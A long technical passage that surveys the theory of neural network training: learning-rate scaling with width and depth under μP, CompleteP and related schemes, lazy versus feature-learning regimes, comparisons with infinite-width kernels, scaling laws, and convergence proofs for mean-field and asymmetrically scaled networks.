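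They also measured how much each layer's updates changed the activations that followed. In fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10 at c = ½, the hidden layers' contributions did not depend on width, while the input layer's shrank as width grew. Both trends already held accurately at a width of 512.

The scaling is different for Adam because Adam rescales the gradients to roughly equal size. If every entry of a hidden matrix changes by about η, the changes add up over m aligned activations, so η must be of order 1/m for the features to change by order 1. In deep fully connected networks trained with Adam, the best rate was close to 1/m under both losses, which suggests that Adam provides some of the protection that cross-entropy gives SGD.

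In language models trained with Adam, the best learning rate fell more slowly with width, at about 1/√m. The scaling moved towards 1/m when Haas and colleagues removed the trainable parameters of LayerNorm, which rescales activations inside a transformer. Each of those parameters acts on a single neuron, so their scaling involves no sum over m, as in an input layer, and they can be trained at much larger rates than the hidden matrices.

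If cross-entropy's advantage comes from tolerating large outputs, it should shrink in μP, where outputs stay bounded. Haas and colleagues compared the two losses in eight-layer networks trained with SGD on three image datasets. Cross-entropy reached much higher training accuracy than the squared loss in the standard parameterisation, but the squared loss did better in μP.

Everett and co-workers recommended a hybrid of standard initial weights and μP's learning rates, trained with Adam. Haas and colleagues found that the hybrid's largest stable learning rate did not change with width, as their theory predicts, but that its best learning rate fell with width on image data. Others had found that the best rate did not change with width on language data. The number of classes may account for the difference. The output matrix amplifies changes in the last hidden layer by about 1 + √(m/k), where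 m is the width and k is the number of outputs. At a width of 4,096, this factor is about 21 for ten image classes but only 1.3 for a vocabulary of 50,000 words. A language model's outputs would therefore start to grow noticeably only once its width approached the size of its vocabulary.

### The rate and the strength of feature learning

Networks that learn features at every width can still differ in how strongly those features change. Atanasov and colleagues controlled this strength with a constant γ that divides the network's output. For a μP network, γ corresponds to 1/(α√m) in the neural tangent parameterisation. They varied γ over ten orders of magnitude, trained at many learning rates for each value, and drew a fresh batch of examples at every step. The pattern of success and failure depended on the loss function but not on the architecture.

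They explain the pattern with a network of L weight matrices, each reduced to a single number. All L numbers start at 1 and stay equal, so one weight w describes the network. After subtracting the initial value, the output is (w^L − 1)/γ, and the target is 1. The network fits the target at w = (1 + γ)^(1/L), where the sharpness is

(L²/γ²) w^(2L−2).

If γ is small, w barely moves from 1, which gives the lazy threshold, proportional to γ². If γ is large, w has to grow to about γ^(1/L). The sharpness at the end of training is then about L²γ^(−2/L), so the threshold is proportional to γ^(2/L).

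With L = 5 and γ = 100, for example, w has to grow from 1 to 2.5. The sharpness rises from 0.0025 to about 4, so the learning rate threshold falls from 800 to 0.5. A rate chosen from the sharpness at the start would be far too large by the end. In real networks with large γ, the loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped, sometimes in several steps. The last hidden layer was already aligning with the labels during the plateau. The drop coincided with a rise in sharpness to about 2/η, as at the edge of stability.

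The learning rate must also be large enough for the network to make progress within T steps. For a lazy network, the minimum η is of order γ²/T. For large γ, it is γ/T, because the features have to move before the loss can fall. This minimum rises faster with γ than the maximum of γ^(2/L), so above some value of γ no rate works. In the five-matrix model with 1,000 steps, the minimum reaches the maximum at γ of about 100,000, ignoring constants. More training steps raise this limit on γ. Given enough steps, networks with large γ did as well as or better than networks with γ = 1.

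In the lazy regime, the largest learning rate at which training recovers also depends on the loss function. It is proportional to γ² for a squared loss and to γ for cross-entropy. Apart from the learning rates of the input and output layers, a network in the standard parameterisation behaves like a μP network with γ = 1/√m. Substituting this value gives limits proportional to 1/m for a squared loss and 1/√m for cross-entropy, which match the exponents that Haas and colleagues found by varying the width.

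### Does the best rate carry over to wider networks?

If the best learning rate under μP does not depend on width, engineers can tune it on a small network and use it on a large one. Experiments had suggested this independence for several years before *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2026) proved it for a restricted case. Hayou takes a deep network without activation functions, freezes the first and last matrices, and trains the L matrices between them by gradient descent on a squared loss. The best rate is the one that gives the lowest training loss after a chosen number of steps.

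After one step, the output is a polynomial in η. The coefficient of η stays of order 1 as the network widens, and the coefficient of ηᵏ shrinks at least as fast as m^(−(k−1)/2). The loss therefore becomes a simple quadratic in η, and its minimum converges to

(n/L) × yᵀKy / ‖Ky‖²,

where K is the matrix of inner products between inputs, divided by their dimension d. At a finite width, the best rate differs from this limit by about 1/√m. For a single example with an input of length √d, the limit is 1/L, which splits the work of fitting the label equally among the L trained matrices. Hayou proves that the best rate after any fixed number of steps also converges to a constant above zero. In the standard parameterisation it tends to zero.

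The restrictions exclude much of what makes μP interesting. With L = 1, the model is exactly linear in its trained weights, so its kernel never changes. The theorem also compares networks of different widths after the same number of steps, whereas large models usually train for longer than small ones.

Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, asked which parts of μP matter in practice. They point out that practical training violates several assumptions of the theory. It takes far more steps than the network has neurons per layer, the amount of data grows with the model, and updates never fully align with activations. For each scaling, they measured how well a simple formula predicted the final loss across widths and rates, whether an error in the chosen rate did more harm in wider models, and how low the loss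 was at large width.

Kalra and Barkeshli trained language models with widths from 128 to 2,048 using AdamW for 10,000 steps. For the standard parameterisation they used a learning rate of order 1/m in every layer. μP differs from it in the learning rates of the embedding layer (which looks up a vector for each input word) and the LayerNorm parameters, the initial size of the output weights, and a scaling factor in the attention mechanism. They tried all 16 combinations of these four differences.

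The standard parameterisation and μP reached similar losses, and in both, errors in the learning rate did less harm as width grew. But the standard parameterisation trained less stably, and the formula's error was about three times larger. Raising its embedding layer's learning rate by a factor of m removed most of that difference, and lowering the embedding layer's rate in μP brought the instability back. When Kalra and Barkeshli slowed the embedding layer's training in μP early on, the final loss was 0.1 to 0.2 higher.

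The count of powers predicts that the embedding layer needs a learning rate m times larger than the hidden layers under Adam, since a lookup involves no sum over m. It does not predict that a layer that learns too slowly destabilises the rest, an effect that Kalra and Barkeshli cannot fully explain. The initial size of the output weights made little difference, which fits Haas and colleagues' finding that large outputs do little harm under cross-entropy. The results on LayerNorm are harder to reconcile. Kalra and Barkeshli saw more instability when they raised its rate in the standard parameterisation, but no effect when they lowered it in μP. Their evidence comes from one dataset and one random seed per setting, with models of up to about a billion parameters.

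The degree of alignment between weights and activations remains disputed. In *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers*, Shigida, Hanin and Gromov (2026) studied nGPT, a transformer that rescales its weight vectors and activations to length 1. Its original design adjusts some settings to the size of the model, but its best learning rate still shifted with width. They measured partial alignment between its weights and activations.

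In this network, each activation is of order 1/√m. Adam changes every weight by about η, so a fully aligned update changes an activation by m × η × 1/√m = η√m. For this change to match the activation's size, η must be of order 1/m. An update with no alignment changes the activation by only √m × η × 1/√m = η, which allows a rate of order 1/√m. Shigida and colleagues chose the exponent halfway between, m^(−3/4), for the hidden and output matrices. With this scaling, the best base rate hardly changed with width in 12-layer models trained on about 21 billion tokens (pieces of text), and transfer was somewhat better than with μP's exponent. Haas and colleagues found that alignment hardly depended on width, but they used ordinary transformers and a different measure, so the two results do not directly conflict.

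### The same problem in depth

Adding layers can also make a network lazy. A transformer is a residual network, whose blocks update a running vector:

h_(l+1) = h_l + L^(−p) F_l(h_l),

where L is now the number of blocks and p sets how much each block contributes. The running vector stays finite at the start if p is at least ½, because random contributions from L blocks add up to about √L times one of them. Values above 1 would make each block's contribution too small to matter. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, compared p = ½ and p = 1, the two main candidates.

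Updates from different blocks add up in the same direction, so each block should change the running vector by about 1/L. Dey and colleagues work out what this requires in a toy block with two weights, F(h) = w₂w₁h. Each weight has to change by about L^(p−1). The part of the resulting change that is linear in the weight updates has size

L^(−p) × L^(p−1) = 1/L,

as required. The part that comes from both weights changing together has size

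L^(−p) × L^(2(p−1)) = L^(p−2).

The non-linear part is smaller than the linear part by a factor of L^(1−p). At p = ½ this factor is √L, so in a network of 100 blocks the non-linear part is about a tenth of the linear one. Each block therefore approaches its linearised model as the network deepens. At p = 1 the two parts are the same size at any depth. Dey and colleagues call this scaling CompleteP. The argument extends to blocks with more weights.

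In language models of 2 to 128 layers, each trained on 300 million tokens, the best learning rate and initial scale stayed the same across depths only at p = 1. Models tuned at two layers and then deepened with p = ½, or with no depth scaling, did not improve consistently. When the amount of training data grew with the model, the choice of learning rate mattered less, but p = 1 still gave the lowest loss.

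At 1.5 billion parameters (excluding embeddings), p = 1 needed 11.8% less computation at 32 layers, and 34.4% less at 179 layers, than μP without depth scaling to reach the same loss. The alternative, p = ½, needed more computation than μP at both depths. The researchers calculated these savings from a formula they had fitted to three model sizes.

Other groups disagree about p = ½. Yang and co-workers argued that this value works best because it lets different layers learn different features, and that no p lets the best learning rate carry over exactly between depths. According to Shigida and colleagues, a later study by Mlodozeniec and co-workers found that the best rate carried over at both p = ½ and p = 1. Shigida and colleagues consider transfer at p = 1 uncontested, though possibly with less varied features.

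## Do networks with fixed features perform as well as ordinary ones?

The convergence guarantees cover networks whose features barely change during training. If such networks were as accurate as ordinary ones, the guarantees might explain ordinary training too. Convolutional networks with fixed features usually do worse than ordinary ones on images, sometimes by more than 30 percentage points. Fully connected networks with fixed features often do as well as ordinary ones, or better. Most of these comparisons date from 2019 and 2020. Since then, theorists have worked mainly on which tasks produce an accuracy gap and how it grows with training time.

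### Lazy versions of standard image networks

Chizat and colleagues tested lazy training on VGG-11, a convolutional network, with CIFAR-10 images. Using the same scaling as in their theory, they trained the network for 70 epochs at each of eight values of the output scale α, from 1 (ordinary training) to 10⁷. Test accuracy dropped significantly as α rose and then levelled off, which suggests that the network gradually became lazy. With α below 1, the training loss diverged at the learning rate they used, so the experiment does not show whether stronger feature learning would have helped.

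They then tried to make the lazy networks as accurate as they could. Widening usually improves a network, so they gave VGG-11 eight times as many channels and ResNet-18, a residual network, seven times as many, the most their hardware allowed. They trained both at α = 10⁷ with a cross-entropy loss and checked that the neurons were active on the same images after training as before. The table compares these networks with their ordinary versions and with two published linear classifiers, one using random features and the other using features designed from a mathematical transform of the image.

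| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-18, linearised | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Wide VGG-11, linearised | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Linear classifier on designed features | – | 82.3% |
| Linear classifier on random features | – | 84.2% |
| Wide VGG-11, ordinary | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Wide ResNet-18, ordinary | 99.4% | 91.0% |

The linearised networks did far worse than their ordinary versions, but they also did more than 20 points worse than the other linear methods, so fixed features alone cannot account for the whole loss. A linear model with many more weights than examples can usually fit its training data exactly, yet the two linearised networks got about four in ten training images wrong. They had not finished training, which probably explains some of the loss. Their test accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well they would eventually have done.

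### Exponential convergence that takes too long

Chizat and colleagues prove that a sufficiently lazy, overparameterised network converges exponentially, but at a rate proportional to λ_min, which may be tiny.

The kernel of the linearised VGG-11, computed on 500 images, may explain why the network learned so slowly. With ten outputs per image, the kernel has 5,000 eigenvalues. The ten largest were about ten times larger than the next ones, and the rest fell roughly as 1/i, where i is the rank of the eigenvalue. Images made of random pixels gave a similar pattern, so the problem seems to come from the architecture rather than the photographs.

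A rough calculation, not in the paper, shows what this means for training. The measured pattern makes the i-th eigenvalue about λ_max/i. If this pattern continues across all 500,000 eigenvalues of the full training set, each step at a learning rate of 1/λ_max multiplies the error along the i-th eigenvector by about 1 − 1/i. With batches of 128 images, 70 epochs amount to about 27,000 steps.

| Rank i of the direction | Steps to halve the error | Error left after 27,000 steps |
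|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69 | Almost none |
| 10,000 | 6,900 | 6.5% |
| 100,000 | 69,000 | 76% |
| 500,000 | 350,000 | 95% |

Under these assumptions, the theorem guarantees only a 1.4% reduction in total error after 70 epochs. Guaranteeing a hundredfold reduction would take about 9 million steps, or more than 23,000 epochs. The calculation treats SGD as full-batch gradient descent and ignores the experiment's learning-rate decay, which would slow training further. The real networks did better than the guarantee because, as Marreddy and Liu found, the labels of real images lie mostly along the fast directions.

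Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) met the same problem in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, where they trained a linearised convolutional network with global average pooling, which averages each channel over the whole image before the last layer. They tried several learning rates and strengths of regularisation, but the network's best training accuracy was below 90% even after more than 10 million steps. Its test accuracy was about 70%, worse than that of either the ordinary network or the infinite-width kernel. They attribute this to pooling, which multiplies the ratio of λ_max to λ_min by the number of pixels, or 1,024 for CIFAR-10.

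George, Lajoie and Baratin (2022), in *Lazy vs hasty*, trained a nearly linear ResNet-18 (α = 100) to convergence in 1,000 epochs, against 200 for the ordinary network. They also replaced 15% of the training labels with random ones. The ordinary network learned mostly the correct labels first and the wrong ones late in training. The nearly linear network learned both kinds together for much of the run, and its best test loss was higher. A convergence theorem that treats all labels alike cannot capture this difference.

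### Skipping the training

Slow convergence is a defect of gradient descent on a badly conditioned kernel. It need not limit what the fixed features can do. If a linearised model starts with an output of zero and trains until its error vanishes, its prediction for a new input x is

f(x) = k(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ y,

where k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each training input, H is the tangent kernel and y holds the labels. A computer can solve this equation directly, which gives the result of infinitely long training without any training steps.

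*On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) gives an efficient way to compute the infinite-width kernel of a convolutional network exactly. It also proves that a wide enough fully connected ReLU network with a small initial output, once fully trained, makes nearly the same prediction as the corresponding kernel predictor on any given test input. The kernel's accuracy is therefore a good guide to how well a network in the guaranteed regime would perform.

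They compared the exact kernels with ordinary 1,024-channel networks on the full CIFAR-10 dataset. They trained the networks with plain SGD and a squared loss, without batch normalisation or data augmentation.

| Layers | Network, no pooling | Kernel, no pooling | Network, pooling | Kernel, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.97% | 64.47% | 63.81% | 70.47% |
| 4 | 60.20% | 65.52% | 80.93% | 75.93% |
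| 6 | 64.11% | 66.03% | 83.75% | 76.73% |
| 11 | 69.48% | 65.90% | 82.92% | 77.43% |
| 21 | 75.57% | 64.09% | 83.30% | 77.08% |

The best kernel reached 77.43% accuracy, over 15 points more than the best linearised network of Chizat and colleagues, although the architectures differ. The kernels beat the shallowest networks, but going from 3 to 21 layers without pooling raised the ordinary network's accuracy by almost 16 points and slightly lowered the kernel's. Arora and colleagues conclude that finite width has benefits that theories of the kernel regime do not capture, so these theories probably cannot fully explain the success of neural networks.

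Kernel accuracy kept improving after that. *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2019) added a form of local pooling, a fixed first layer made of random image patches, and mirror images of the training data. The resulting kernel reached 89%, the same as AlexNet, the convolutional network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. Lee and colleagues made other improvements, such as removing correlations between pixels beforehand and averaging predictions over augmented copies of the data, and their best kernel with global pooling reached 84.8%.

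These gains came from choices that researchers built into the kernel or the data, not from features that the model learned from the labels. The best kernels were often Gaussian process kernels, which describe infinitely wide networks that train only their last layer. The 89% and 84.8% results both come from this kind of kernel. Lee and colleagues found that it usually beats the tangent kernel, which describes lazy training of every layer. So in the infinite-width limit, training the hidden layers lazily was usually worse than leaving them at their random initial values.

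Poor conditioning also makes the direct solution harder to compute. Lee and colleagues found that, for kernels with global pooling, rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic became a problem at about 10,000 examples because the smallest eigenvalues are too small to represent accurately. Computing such a kernel for all of CIFAR-10 in 64-bit arithmetic took around 1,200 GPU-hours.

Lee and colleagues suggest one reason why fixed features hurt convolutional networks in particular. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position, so shifting an image shifts the layer's activations by the same amount. In the infinite-width limit, this property has no effect on the outputs of a network without pooling. When they shifted the test images, a wide convolutional network without pooling lost accuracy as quickly as a fully connected one, whereas a narrow convolutional network trained with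 weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, lost much less. The convergence theorems describe the wide regime, in which convolutional networks without pooling lose much of the benefit of their architecture.

### Where fixed features do as well or better

Fully connected networks with three layers of 2,048 neurons, by contrast, did worse than infinite-width kernels in the experiments of Lee and colleagues, even when trained with large learning rates, weight decay and early stopping. Averaging the predictions of several networks that started from different random weights removed this difference. Lee and colleagues conclude that single networks do worse mainly because their predictions vary with the random starting weights, while the kernel's prediction does not.

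Geiger and colleagues compared lazy training with feature learning by varying α√m, which sets the boundary between the two regimes. They used 10,000 training examples and split the classes of each dataset into two groups.

| Network | Data | Training method | More accurate regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | MNIST, handwritten letters, CIFAR-10 | Gradient flow | Lazy |
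| Fully connected, 3 or 9 hidden layers | Fashion-MNIST | Gradient flow | Lazy |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | CIFAR-10 | Adam | Lazy |
| Fully connected, 5 hidden layers | MNIST reduced to 10 coordinates | Gradient flow | Feature learning, slightly |
| Convolutional, 4 hidden layers | CIFAR-10 | Adam | Feature learning |
| Convolutional, 4 hidden layers | Fashion-MNIST | Adam | Unclear |

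On Fashion-MNIST, lazy training kept its advantage when Geiger and colleagues averaged 20 fully connected networks in each regime, so random variation does not explain all of it. The features such a network learns from 10,000 flattened images can be worse than the ones it started with. The convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST did best in a narrow range of α between the two regimes. The conclusions we can draw from the table are limited because the classes were grouped at random. A group with both trousers and handbags, for example, has no common visual feature. Geiger and colleagues propose repeating the test with groups that make intuitive sense.

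Small datasets also favour fixed features. *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (2019) compared convolutional tangent kernels with ResNet-34 on random subsets of CIFAR-10. With 10 images, the 14-layer kernel reached 15.33% accuracy and the network 14.59%. The kernel's lead was largest at 320 images (36.57% against 33.15%). It was still about one point ahead at 640, but at 1,280 the network could beat it.

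The advantage of feature learning appears to grow with the amount of data. Geiger and colleagues report a study by Paccolat and co-workers, who trained a convolutional network on MNIST datasets of many sizes. Feature learning performed better at every size. The test error fell as n^(−1/2) with feature learning and as n^(−1/3) with lazy training, where n is the number of examples. With 100 times more data, the error would fall by a factor of 10 with feature learning and 4.6 with lazy training.

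### Is the optimiser to blame?

Sernau (2024) argues in *Infinite Width Models That Work* that an infinitely wide network does not need to learn features, because its random hidden layers already contain every possible feature and the last layer only has to give large weights to the useful ones. Sernau proves that any small change in the distribution of the hidden weights has an equivalent change in the last layer, so freezing the hidden weights does not restrict what the network can represent. Sernau therefore rejects the usual explanation of the gap and blames the optimiser, since the standard kernel describes training with SGD, while the most successful networks use methods such as Adam.

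Sernau derived a kernel for a modified version of Adam and tested it in a six-layer language model trained for 40,000 steps on web text. Sernau replaced the model's fully connected blocks with versions whose first weight matrix was frozen, a standard kernel of the same width, or the Adam-like kernel. The standard kernel had a higher loss than the frozen blocks, although neither learns features. The Adam-like kernel had a loss close to that of the frozen blocks across a range of widths.

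This is good evidence that the optimiser matters. It does not show that feature learning is unnecessary, because the Adam-like kernel matched the frozen blocks but not the ordinary blocks, which trained all their weights. Sernau expects the difference to vanish at infinite width but leaves testing this to future work. The experiments of Arora and colleagues also suggest that the optimiser is not the whole explanation. Their ordinary networks used plain SGD, which Sernau considers weak, and still beat exact kernels by five to seven points when both had pooling and at least four layers.

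The proof also doesn't account for how hard it is to find a useful feature among random ones. Suppose the labels depend on one direction in a space of 100 dimensions. Only about one random neuron in 20 million points within 60 degrees of it. An infinitely wide network contains such neurons, but its last layer has to give them enormous weights to pick them out from the rest. With limited data, a kernel method strongly favours solutions with small weights, so it needs a great many examples to find this one.

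### Targets that need too many examples

A counting argument makes this limitation precise. After training, a kernel's prediction is a weighted sum of n functions of x, one for each training input. The kernel and the training inputs determine these functions, so the labels affect only the n weights.

Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions and the label is a polynomial of degree ℓ in w · x, where w is a single unknown direction. Such a target is called a single-index model. Suppose also that no polynomial of lower degree can predict any part of it. As w varies, the possible targets span a space of dimension N, which is d(d + 1)/2 − 1 for degree 2 and roughly d³/6 for degree 3. Because no direction is special, n fixed functions can explain at most a fraction n/N of the target's variance, on average over w. This bound holds for every fixed kernel, even with the best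 possible weights.

For d = 100 and degree 3, N is 171,600, so a kernel with 10,000 examples explains less than 6% of the variance on average. A network that can move its neurons only has to find the 100 numbers in w. The search may still be slow when the target has no simpler component that points towards w, because gradient descent then has little to guide it. When the target does have simpler components, learning them first can help with the harder ones. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2025) cites several studies of such "staircase" targets, in which feature learning brings large improvements in high dimensions.

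Other theorems compare trained networks with kernels. Li, Ma and Zhang proved in 2020 that gradient descent on an overparameterised two-layer ReLU network can learn certain smaller networks with d neurons to an error well below 1/d, from a number of examples polynomial in d. Any kernel method with polynomially many examples has an error of at least order 1/d on this task. In the same year, Ghorbani, Mei and co-workers showed that kernels do badly when the inputs vary about equally in all directions, as in the counting argument, but that their disadvantage shrinks when the inputs vary mostly along the few directions that determine the labels.

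These results help to explain the mixed experiments. The teacher networks of Chizat and colleagues, with three neurons and 100 input dimensions, are close to the worst case for a kernel. Images are far from evenly spread, so a fully connected kernel can do well on them. For targets like the teacher networks, the convergence theorems still guarantee that a network meeting their conditions will fit its training data. But unless the dataset is enormous, that fit is almost no evidence that the network will do well on new inputs.

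### Scaling laws with and without feature learning

Bordelon and colleagues asked how feature learning changes scaling laws, the formulas for how the loss falls as a power of training time or model size. Their model is a two-layer linear network built on the features of the initial infinite-width kernel. Gradient descent can reweight these features but cannot create new ones. A parameter sets how fast this reweighting happens, and at zero the model trains lazily.

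Suppose that the kernel's k-th largest eigenvalue falls as k^(−c), with c > 1, and that the part of the target beyond the first k eigenfunctions has a variance of order k^(−cβ). The exponent β then measures how easy the task is for the initial kernel. If β > 1, the target lies inside the kernel's function space, so an infinitely wide lazy network could fit it by moving its weights a finite distance. If β < 1, the target lies outside that space, and the distance grows without limit as the network fits the target more closely.

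Lazy training learns the k-th component at a speed proportional to its eigenvalue. By time t it has therefore learned the components up to about k = t^(1/c), and the loss that remains is of order

(t^(1/c))^(−cβ) = t^(−β).

With feature learning and β < 1, the kernel grows during training. If the loss falls as t^(−χ), Bordelon and colleagues find that the kernel grows as t^(1−χ). By time t, training has then had the effect of a time t^(2−χ) with a fixed kernel, and the loss is of order t^(−β(2−χ)). The two expressions for the loss agree only if χ = β(2 − χ), which gives

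χ = 2β/(1 + β).

For very hard tasks, with β close to zero, this is nearly twice the lazy exponent. For β > 1 the kernel does not keep growing, and feature learning lowers the loss by a constant factor without changing the exponent. The table shows how much longer each kind of training must run to halve its loss, calculated from these formulas. The first two values of β are the ones Bordelon and colleagues use for enlarged versions of CIFAR-10 (about 5 million images) and MNIST (about 1 million).

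| Task | β | Lazy exponent | Feature-learning exponent | Extra time to halve the loss, lazy | Extra time to halve the loss, feature learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged CIFAR-10 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.14 | About 10,000 times | About 140 times |
| Enlarged MNIST | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 10 times | 4.5 times |
| Easy artificial task | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.8 times | 1.8 times |

With or without feature learning, a model with N features can learn at most about N components of the target, so its final loss falls as N^(−cβ) for β below 2. Feature learning changes the best way to split a fixed computing budget between model size and training time, because it makes the loss fall faster during training. With c = 2 and β = 0.5, for example, the loss falls as the budget to the power −0.33 with fixed features and −0.40 with feature learning.

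To test the formula on non-linear networks, Bordelon and colleagues trained four-layer networks on functions of a single angle, whose difficulty they could set exactly. The measured exponents matched the predictions for tasks on both sides of β = 1. Convolutional networks trained on the enlarged MNIST also followed the formula. On the enlarged CIFAR-10, networks with strong feature learning followed it at first but later improved faster than predicted, possibly because real networks can build features that the initial kernel lacks. The theory covers SGD with a squared loss, whereas most large models are trained with cross-entropy and adaptive optimisers such as Adam.

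Both image tasks have β far below 1, as do most real data, according to Bordelon and colleagues. On such tasks, a network of any fixed width eventually stops being lazy, because fitting the data more closely moves the weights further from their starting point until the kernel starts to change. This doesn't contradict the convergence theorems, which apply to a fixed dataset and a width chosen to be large enough for it.

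The model also predicts that feature learning preserves the ranking of architectures, so that one with a higher β than another does better in both regimes. Arora and colleagues had suggested something similar in 2019, after noticing that the accuracy of kernels fitted to only 2,000 images was highly correlated with that of the full networks. They proposed using these small kernels to search for good architectures with little computation. A kernel can therefore be useful for comparing architectures even when it predicts a network's accuracy badly, though Bordelon and colleagues think their prediction about rankings needs more thorough testing.

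Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, worked out the smallest error any method could achieve when the target is a two-layer network with many features. The importance of the i-th feature falls as i^(−q), with q > 1/2. As data accumulate, features become learnable one after another, each abruptly. If k_c of them are learnable, the smallest error is of order k_c d/n. For q = 1, quadrupling the data doubles the number of learnable features and halves the error. Once every feature is learnable, the error falls as 1/n.

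Their derivation is not a rigorous proof, but simulations agree with it. A network with about k_c hidden neurons, trained with Adam, came close to the best possible error, while wider networks overfitted, even though the convergence theorems favour as much width as possible. Nguyen and Barbier do not compare their results with a fixed kernel, but the counting argument allows a rough comparison. Their experiments used 200 input coordinates and 100 features, with the number of examples measured in multiples of 20,000. A fixed kernel would need about 1.35 million examples to capture all of the target's cubic part.

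### Fine-tuning, where the features are already good

Every comparison so far uses features from random weights, which don't depend on the task. Geiger and colleagues instead trained a network, computed its tangent kernel at the end of training and fitted a new model with that kernel held fixed. The new model had essentially the same test error as the trained network. A linear method using the final kernel could therefore get most of the benefit of feature learning.

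Fine-tuning starts from a kernel that the model learned by pretraining on a large dataset. If fine-tuning a language model is close to linear, as the evidence that Simon and colleagues cite suggests, the objections about accuracy are much weaker, because the fixed features are no longer random. This argument is less convincing for a task far from the pretraining data, where the initial error is large and the model may need new features.

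The theorem of Chizat and colleagues could in principle apply to a pretrained network, because it does not assume random starting weights. One would have to subtract the network's initial predictions and raise the output scale. The guaranteed rate would still depend on λ_min, so it could be as slow as it was for VGG-11. The theorem would also not cover pretraining, which is where the network acquired its features.

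## Can convergence be proved while features move and steps are large?

A theorem about pretraining would have to hold while the features change and at learning rates far above the λ_min/n² of the original bounds. Several groups have proved convergence with moving features, and a few have done so with large steps, but they assume infinitely many neurons or special data, or prove something weaker than convergence to zero training loss.

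### Infinitely many neurons

In the mean-field scaling, a two-layer network's output is an average over its neurons, so it is a linear function of the distribution of their weights. A squared loss is therefore convex in this distribution, although it is not convex in the weights.

Convexity alone does not prove convergence. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018) explain why in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks* by comparing the neurons to the particles of a gas. Gradient descent moves each neuron along a continuous path, so it cannot remove neurons from one region and make them appear in a distant one, as the straight route to a better distribution may require.

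*On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* (Chizat and Bach, 2018) gives conditions under which training does not get stuck. Let Ψ(θ) be the rate at which the loss changes when one adds a few neurons with weights θ. At the best distribution of neurons, Ψ is zero at every neuron and is never negative. Training can stop under a weaker condition, when the slope of Ψ is zero at every neuron.

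Homogeneity closes this gap. Doubling both the input and output weights of a ReLU neuron multiplies its contribution by four, so Ψ(θ) scales with the square of the length of θ. If Ψ is negative in some direction, a neuron pointing that way grows exponentially, which changes the output and lowers the loss. Training therefore cannot converge to a distribution that leaves such a direction unused, provided some neuron points there. Covering every direction takes infinitely many neurons, and Chizat and Bach prove that continuous motion preserves this coverage.

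They conclude that if gradient flow converges, it converges to a global minimum, but they could not rule out a flow that never settles. The theorem gives no width, training time or learning rate. It covers the ReLU only with a modified parameterisation, because the kink in the ordinary one prevents them from defining the flow. In a small experiment with two-dimensional weights and a teacher of four neurons, a student with 5 neurons failed and students with 10 and 100 succeeded. Convergence rates do exist in some mean-field settings, and *Mean-Field Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) reports global optimality with exponential convergence.

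Mei and colleagues relate the infinite network to finite ones trained with SGD that uses each example only once. If each neuron has D weights, the infinite-width equation describes the finite network well when the width is much larger than D and the step size is much smaller than 1/D. The width condition does not depend on the number of examples. In a simulation with 800 neurons, 40 input coordinates and a step size of 10⁻⁶, the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors were distributed much as the equation predicted. The equation can also predict that SGD will fail, so an accurate approximation does not guarantee convergence.

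One way to get a guarantee is to add Gaussian noise to every step and shrink the weights slightly. The noise spreads the neurons out, so the proof does not need homogeneity. Training then converges in a number of steps that does not depend on the width, though it may depend on D. It minimises the loss plus penalties on large weights and on concentrated distributions of neurons, so the final loss is generally above the minimum.

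### A few neurons with large factors

A finite network can have both a global guarantee and moving features if its neurons do not all carry the same factor. In *Over-parameterised Shallow Neural Networks with Asymmetrical Node Scaling*, Caron, Ayed and colleagues (2025) replace the usual 1/√m in front of neuron j by the square root of

s/m + (1 − s)cⱼ,

where s is between 0 and 1 and the fixed numbers cⱼ decrease and add up to 1 (over the m neurons, after rescaling). At s = 1 this is the neural tangent parameterisation. With s = 0.5, cⱼ proportional to 1/j² and 10,000 neurons, the first neuron has a factor of about 0.55 and the 5,000th a factor of 0.007. Each neuron's speed is proportional to its factor, so the first few neurons can move a long way.

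The proof splits the tangent kernel into two parts, H = A + B, where A contains the terms with s/m and B the terms with (1 − s)cⱼ. Neither part has negative eigenvalues, so the smallest eigenvalue of H is at least that of A, however B changes. How much A changes depends on the average distance the neurons move. Since the squared factors add up to 1, the average factor is at most 1/√m, so the change in A goes to zero as the width grows, even though a few neurons keep moving.

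The smallest eigenvalue of H then stays above sλ_min/4, and the loss decays at least as fast as exp(−sλ_min t/2) under gradient flow. For smooth activation functions and inputs of length at most 1, a width of order n⁴/(λ_min⁴s²δ) is sufficient. Up to logarithms and the dependence on δ, this is Song and Yang's requirement divided by s². For gradient descent, the learning rate must be at most of order sλ_min/n², so the steps are even smaller than in the theorem of Du and colleagues.

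Caron and colleagues define features as moving if their relative change does not vanish as the network widens, and show that this happens exactly when s is below 1. For non-linear activation functions, they prove this for the first gradient step, assuming that the labels are random and continuous and that the function always increases. They acknowledge that their definition does not measure whether the new features are useful.

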